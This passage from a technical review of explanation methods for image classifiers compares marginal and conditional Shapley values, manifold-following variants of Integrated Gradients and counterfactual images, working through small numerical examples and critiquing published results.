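The argument for marginal sampling is that an explanation of a model should not credit a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues report that Janzing and colleagues (2019) object to conditional sampling on these grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional sampling still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use.

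They consider marginal sampling better for a person whom a bank has refused a loan. Using real loan data, they trained a linear model of the risk of default and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, up to ten in turn. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. The arithmetic makes this almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal credit is

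$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where β_i is the feature's weight and μ_i its average. This is exactly how much the output falls when x_i is replaced by μ_i. The experiment illustrates which question marginal sampling answers, but it isn't independent evidence for that version.

Supporters of conditional sampling argue that a model's response to impossible inputs is irrelevant to its use, may be arbitrary, and can be altered to hide discrimination. Conditional sampling also suits scientists who want to use a model to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Marginal values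 did better when they used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so a scientist can also deal with correlation by choosing a different model.

Marginal and conditional sampling suit different questions. Marginal sampling estimates how the model's output would change if we replaced one feature and left the others alone. Conditional sampling estimates how much knowing that feature helps predict the model's output on real inputs. Chen and colleagues think most users of explanations want to understand the model itself, and they recommend marginal sampling for those users.

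A hospital checking its X-ray classifier needs to answer the marginal question. Suppose a marker appears mostly on films from a ward with very ill patients, and the network reads only the lungs. Conditional sampling would assign importance to the marker, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Greying out the marker could also mislead the hospital if the network reacts to the grey. The best test is to replace the marker with ordinary film background, provided that some films of equally ill patients have no marker. This changes only one feature and keeps the image close to the manifold. This kind of replacement is much harder for a single pixel, since natural images rarely differ in only one pixel.

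*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that Shapley values should depend on why features are correlated. In its linear example with two features, the causal values equal the marginal ones when the features share a common cause, and the conditional ones when the features influence each other. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because they show the same surface, and neither affects the other. This approach therefore seems to favour marginal values for images, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

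Better estimates have not settled the dispute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) called it an ongoing debate, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

### Explanations from unaltered data

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid altered inputs by requiring that an explanation use only the original dataset. To score each pixel of an image, their method, DFAX, estimates how common the pixel's value is among images the classifier assigns to the same class, then subtracts how common it is among all other images.

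Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets, including two of small images. In their deletion test, a lower score means the classifier's confidence fell faster. On handwritten digits, DFAX scored 0.16, compared with 0.48 for marginal Shapley values and 0.64 for a random ranking. On small pictures of clothing, DFAX scored 0.23, compared with 0.39 for marginal Shapley values and 0.31 for a random ranking.

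However, this test replaced the deleted pixels with random noise, producing the kind of unnatural image that Li and Ting exclude from explanations. They reply that their rule applies to building explanations, not to evaluating them. But the fall in confidence is equally ambiguous in both cases.

DFAX also considers one pixel at a time. Suppose two independent pixels are each black or white with equal probability, and the class depends on whether they match. Each pixel is black half the time in both classes, so both get a score of zero, although the classifier needs both. DFAX also uses nothing about the classifier except its predictions. If one classifier uses the lungs, another uses the marker, and both predict the same classes for every film, their maps are identical. DFAX can describe what distinguishes the predicted classes in the data, but it can't show the hospital which part of the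 film its network uses.

### Reporting what replaced the pixels

Since these choices can reverse the result, readers need to know which ones a study made. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to five choices that authors often leave unstated:

- what it means for a feature to be absent,
- the reference input for comparison,
- the path from the reference to the image,
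- the distribution of altered inputs,
- the rule for passing credit back through a network.

They link off-manifold inputs to these choices and recommend that authors report them alongside every heatmap. For a deletion test, authors would state whether they replaced the deleted pixels with grey, blur, noise, another image or the output of a generative model. It would also help to report the classifier's accuracy after the same amount of random deletion, with and without retraining. In the ImageNet experiment by Hooker and colleagues, this accuracy was 0.5 per cent without retraining and 63.53 per cent with it, and readers can learn much more about the deletion test from these two figures than from the saliency maps alone.

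## Explanation methods that follow the manifold

Bordt and colleagues suggest that explanation methods should try to align their maps with the data manifold. Several researchers have attempted this by changing Integrated Gradients, which adds up a classifier's gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the image it explains.

Most images on that line are unnatural to some degree. If the baseline is black, they are dimmer copies of the photograph. A copy at half brightness could pass for an underexposed photograph, but at 1 per cent brightness no pixel value exceeds 3 out of 255, and few training images are that dark.

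In an example from *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024), the classifier's output along the straight line rises steeply near the black end and then levels off. Zaher and colleagues argue that gradients on the long flat stretch add mostly noise to the map.

### The total is the same for any path

The straight line is only the simplest choice, and the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that the method extends easily to any path. Let γ(t) be a smooth path from the baseline x′ at t = 0 to the image x at t = 1. The score of pixel i is

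$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

By the chain rule, the pixel scores add up to

$$\sum_i A_i = \int_0^1 \nabla S_c(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}S_c(\gamma(t))\,dt = S_c(x)-S_c(x').$$

Completeness therefore holds for every smooth path, whether or not its images look natural, so it gives no reason to prefer one path to another.

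The individual pixel scores depend on the path. Suppose a classifier's output is x₁x₂, where x₁ measures how visible a dog's nose is and x₂ how visible its ears are, and both rise from 0 to 1 along the path. If the nose appears first, the output stays at zero until the ears appear, so the ears get all the credit, and if the order is reversed, the nose gets it all. Along a straight line, both rise together and each gets ½.

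### Integrating along a geodesic

Manifold Integrated Gradients (MIG) uses a path on the surface that a VAE has learned:

1. Train a VAE on the images, with plain black and white images added so that it can reproduce the baselines.
2. Pass every image through the VAE and train the classifier on the resulting copies.
3. Encode the baseline and the image as latent vectors, and find a geodesic between them.
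4. Decode the points along the geodesic. At each one, multiply the classifier's gradient by the change in each pixel value to the next point, and add up the results.

For step 3, Zaher and colleagues use the chain of latent vectors from Shao and colleagues. They replace the encoder's Jacobian with the decoder's exact Jacobian, and they found this change crucial for accurate geodesics.

The surface is not very low-dimensional. The VAE compresses images of 110,592 values into 9,216 latent numbers, so a random vector could have about 0.29 of its length in the surface's tangent space.

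The path also starts far from any photograph. The VAE is trained on black images and pictures of pets, but nothing in between, and Hauberg's work on geodesics suggests that a path across such a gap depends mainly on how the decoder extrapolates. In one of Zaher and colleagues' examples, the area around a dog's nose appears before the rest of the dog. The training images contain no partly formed dogs, so this order comes from the decoder, though Zaher and colleagues take it as a sign that the path captures how pixels depend on each other. In the x₁x₂ example, the order in which the features change determines which one gets the credit.

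### What the curved path does not fix

Moving along the manifold keeps the images natural, but it doesn't remove the normal part of the gradient at those images, which can change the individual pixel scores without changing their total. Suppose a stretch of the path moves by (1, 1) and the gradient there is (4, −2). The pixel scores are 4 × 1 = 4 and −2 × 1 = −2. The tangent part of the gradient is (1, 1) and the normal part is (3, −3). Removing the normal part changes the pixel scores to 1 and 1. The total is still 2, because the normal part is perpendicular to the path and contributes 3 − 3 = 0.

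Two classifiers that agree on every natural image can still get different explanation maps, even when the path from the baseline to the image stays on the manifold. If images have two pixels, and their values are equal in every natural image, the scores 4x₁ − 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ agree on all natural images. But for the image (1, 1) and a black baseline, the first classifier's map is (4, −2) and the second's is (1, 1).

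A geodesic aligns only the steps between images with the manifold, so the example contradicts Zaher and colleagues' claim that geodesics make integrated gradients align with the manifold. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, that MIG does not ensure that the map lies in the tangent space.

The normal part of the gradient is probably large in practice. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that search a generator for images resembling a classifier's training data. In classifiers with standard training, the loss gradient stayed poorly aligned with the tangent space throughout the search. MIG also evaluates gradients at generated images, so those gradients are likely to have large normal parts too.

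Applying the tangent projector at every step would give both classifiers the map (1, 1) without changing the total. But it would give the same map for the score 2x₁, which does not depend on the second pixel, much as conditional Shapley values assign importance to a feature that the model does not use.

### How well MIG did in its own trials

Zaher and colleagues tested MIG on photographs of 37 breeds of pet and 102 kinds of flower. Their first measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. Infidelity measures how badly the map predicts changes in the classifier's output. For a change ξ in the image, it is

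$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\big(\xi\cdot A - (S(x)-S(x-\xi))\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower is better for both:

| Method | Pets: sensitivity | Pets: infidelity | Flowers: sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Path from a blurred image | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Average over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| MIG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

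The margins are large, but a blank map might beat all four methods. Its sensitivity is zero, and its infidelity is the mean squared change in output, which is at most 1 if the output is a probability. The infidelity formula also suits gradients better than contributions, because it multiplies each attribution by the perturbation. For an output of 2x at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients correctly gives a contribution of 6. With a perturbation of ξ = 3, the formula compares 3 × 6 = 18 with the true change of 6, while the plain gradient of 2 gives 3 × 2 = 6. Part of MIG's advantage could therefore come from smaller attribution values.

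They also altered images slightly to make the Integrated Gradients map resemble that of a different image, without changing the classifier's output. They compared each method's maps before and after the alteration, using a similarity index on which identical maps score 1. Across three networks and both datasets, MIG scored 0.71 to 0.91, averaging over noisy copies scored 0.52 to 0.69, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.35 to 0.48.

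This attack targeted Integrated Gradients, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target MIG. They attribute MIG's robustness partly to the VAE, which removes much of the alteration when it copies the image. The map therefore describes the cleaned copy, which helps someone who wants a stable map of the dog but hinders an engineer looking for signs of tampering.

### Guiding the path by the classifier

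Another variant combines a latent path with Guided Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients to avoid noisy regions. Changing a few pixels at a time usually moves the image off the manifold. For example, if two pixels always have equal values in natural images, changing only one of them produces an image off the manifold. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same rule to latent numbers. At each step, the method moves the latent numbers with the smallest gradients part of the way towards their final values and decodes the result.

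Their analysis assumes a perfect autoencoder, which reproduces every natural image exactly and nothing else. For real VAEs, they claim only that the decoder makes the images on the path more plausible.

The last step is a weak point because a latent number whose gradient stays large may not move until then. The algorithm finally jumps from the last decoded image to the original photograph, using one gradient for the whole jump. If the jump is long, the pixel scores may not add up to the change in output, and much of the map may come from a change that doesn't follow the manifold.

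Kim and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and on the same pet and flower datasets. According to the lay summary of *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, the method gave cleaner and more faithful maps than most path-based methods, but it depends on the quality of the image generator and so needs careful validation before high-stakes use.

### Choosing a baseline that makes the map tangent

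A geodesic still needs a baseline, and different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, as *FRInGe* (2026) points out. Simpson and colleagues keep the straight path and choose the baseline α for each image by gradient descent, so as to minimise the normal part of the finished map:

$$E(\alpha) = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi^{\perp} A(x,\alpha)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where π^⊥ projects onto the normal space. They exclude α = x, which gives a blank map. They also state a condition meant to guarantee a tangent map, but it identifies only a local minimum of E, where the normal part need not be zero.

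They tested the method on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and FER2013, which contains faces with different expressions. In their three example images, the tangent part made up 92% to 95% of the map's squared length, compared with 5% to 24% for four common baselines. For the digit, the tangent part was 97% as long as the whole map, compared with 49% for a black baseline.

They also report that the common baseline methods on CIFAR-10 score well below the level expected of a random vector. However, they compare squared lengths with √(144/3,072) = 0.22, which is the random level for unsquared lengths. The random level for squared lengths is 144/3,072 = 0.05, so the comparison does not show that those maps are worse than random.

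The method was bound to do well on this measure, since it minimises the normal part directly. The trial doesn't measure whether the maps describe the classifier, and the maps can mislead. Take the score 4x₁ − 2x₂ again, at the image (1, 1). With the baseline (0.5, 2), the map is (4 × 0.5, −2 × −1) = (2, 2), which is exactly tangent. It correctly describes the change from that baseline, in which the second pixel darkens from 2 to 1. But a viewer who assumes a black baseline would conclude that brightening the second pixel raises the score, when it lowers the score. The baseline (0.5, 2) is also not a natural image. Simpson and colleagues' theory requires the baseline to lie on the manifold, but E contains no term that keeps it there.

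Riemannian Integrated Gradients, by Costanza and others, is a more abstract generalisation of Integrated Gradients. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* that it defines Integrated Gradients on any compact connected manifold, including one outside pixel space. They report no results for it on images. A manifold outside pixel space has no pixels to score, so producing a saliency map would require a further rule that connects the manifold to the image.

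### A path without a learned manifold

Kim, Lee and two colleagues, who developed the guided latent path, also developed a method that needs no generator. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) subtracts the baseline from the image and uses singular value decomposition to split each colour channel of the difference into simple patterns. It then adds the patterns to the baseline one after another, strongest first, with some overlap.

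For example, a patch of four pixels on a black baseline splits as

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two patterns have strengths 8 and 2. At Kim and colleagues' setting, the even grey appears during the first 40 per cent of the path, and the chequered detail appears between 45 and 85 per cent.

The path adds patterns from strongest to weakest rather than from coarsest to finest, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a horizontal line of 100 equally bright pixels is a single pattern of strength 10, while a diagonal line of 100 such pixels splits into 100 patterns of strength 1. If a picture contains both lines and they share no rows or columns, the path adds the horizontal line first, although both are equally fine.

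Kim and colleagues compared the spectral path with nine other methods, including MIG. They added pixels in order of importance and recorded the classifier's confidence, did the same while deleting pixels, and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. Higher is better:

| Images | Classifier | Straight path | MIG | Blurred to sharp | Spectral path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.359 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
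| Pets | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Pets | InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.327 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| Flowers | InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.282 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

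MIG did slightly worse than the straight path in seven of the nine cases, and barely better in the other two. This is hard to reconcile with the large margins Zaher and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues used classifiers trained on real photographs instead of VAE copies, so any blur in the VAE counts against MIG. A hospital with an existing classifier would be in the same situation. But the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and relies on altered images.

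MIG's scores were also within 0.017 of those for a straight line in latent space. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that VAEs learn surfaces that are only slightly curved.

The spectral path and the path from a blurred image both do well without a model of natural images, and both add broad structure before detail. This order may therefore matter more than staying on a learned manifold. The blurred-image path also starts from a different baseline, which could explain part of its advantage.

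Other tests gave similar results. When Kim and colleagues used the spectral ranking to remove half the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than with any other method. On ImageNet, the spectral method's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 66.9 per cent of cases, compared with 64.8 per cent for the blurred path. This test doesn't alter the images, but it assumes that the classifier relies on the object rather than its surroundings.

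Kim and colleagues state that their mathematical argument for the order of the patterns does not guarantee faithful maps. The spectral path also keeps the component of the gradient normal to the manifold, so it does not solve the problem in the two-pixel example.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows the smallest natural change that would alter the classifier's decision. For an X-ray, it might show how the lungs would have to look for the network to call the patient healthy. The usual approach is to search for an image x that minimises

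$$r(x^\star,x) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x),y'\big),$$

where x* is the original image, r a distance, y′ the desired class and ℓ the loss for that class. If x can be any array of pixels, the same search can produce an adversarial example, in which a change too faint for people to notice alters the predicted class.

Searching among a generator's images avoids much of this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dombrowski and others (2024) drop the distance term and apply ordinary gradient descent to the latent vector. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a small step changes the image in the direction −JJᵀg. In the earlier trough example, at z = (1, 0) with g = (3, 1, 1), this direction is −(5, 1, 10). It is tangent to the surface, but the decoder's stretching exaggerates the change in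 the first latent number. Pegios and others (2024) correct for this with the inverse of the pull-back metric. If we ignore the decoder's uncertainty, the image then moves along −(1, 1, 2), the negative of the tangent part g_T.

Zaher and colleagues object that plain latent descent often strays off the manifold. But they define the manifold as the set of images the generator can produce, so no latent step can leave it. The search can still reach parts of the manifold that contain no realistic images. They also cite evidence that adversarial examples exist on the manifold, which a powerful generator can produce without meaningfully changing the picture.

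Their own method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, measures distance with a second network, one trained to resist adversarial changes. The squared length of a step is a weighted sum of the squared changes in several of that network's layers. The search has two phases:

1. Encode the original image and a real example of the target class in the latent space of a StyleGAN generator, and find the geodesic between them under the new metric.
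2. Release the target end of the path and minimise the path's energy plus the classification loss. At intervals, find the images on the path that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and make the one closest to the original the new end.

The path shrinks back from a real example of the target class instead of growing outwards from the original. Zaher and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier latent-space methods on three image datasets and revealed failures that standard metrics miss.

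They say the metric penalises brittle changes, but judging by the formula, it doesn't penalise those that the robust network ignores. Suppose that network's features change by 1 for each unit of x₁ and by 0.01 for each unit of x₂, and that raising either x₁ or x₂ by 1 would alter the classifier's decision. The squared lengths of these changes are 1 and 0.0001, so the search should favour changing x₂, which barely affects the robust network's features. Protection against such changes has to come from the generator and the real image where the path starts.

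### When the generator leaves something out

Methods that use a generator can describe only what the generator reproduces. Suppose a classifier reports disease when the score 2x₁ + 3x₂ is above 2.3, where x₁ describes the lungs in an X-ray and x₂ is a faint pattern from the scanner that the VAE smooths away. The X-ray (1, 0.2) scores 2.6 and the VAE's reconstruction (1, 0) scores 2.0, so the classifier reports disease only for the original.

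On a path from a black image to the copy, the pixel scores are 2 and 0, so the map shows only the lungs, although the pattern changed the decision. Integrated Gradients on the original film gives 2 and 0.6, so its map also shows the pattern. Kim and colleagues' latent path ends with a jump to the original, which would also recover the 0.6 here because this classifier is linear. A counterfactual search misses the pattern, as the path to the copy does, because every image the generator can produce has x₂ = 0.

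A natural-looking explanation can therefore hide a classifier's reliance on an off-manifold signal. Running the classifier on both the original and its copy is a simple check. In this example, the decision changes although a radiologist would see no difference, so the copy must lack something the classifier uses. Equal outputs are less informative, because the copy may lack two signals whose effects on the output cancel.

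A generator can also link features that the classifier treats separately. In the earlier X-ray example, the generator may learn to add the marker whenever it draws diseased lungs. A counterfactual would then change both the lungs and the marker, whichever one the classifier uses. Replacing only the marker would test whether the classifier depends on it, but the generator would be unlikely to produce the resulting image.
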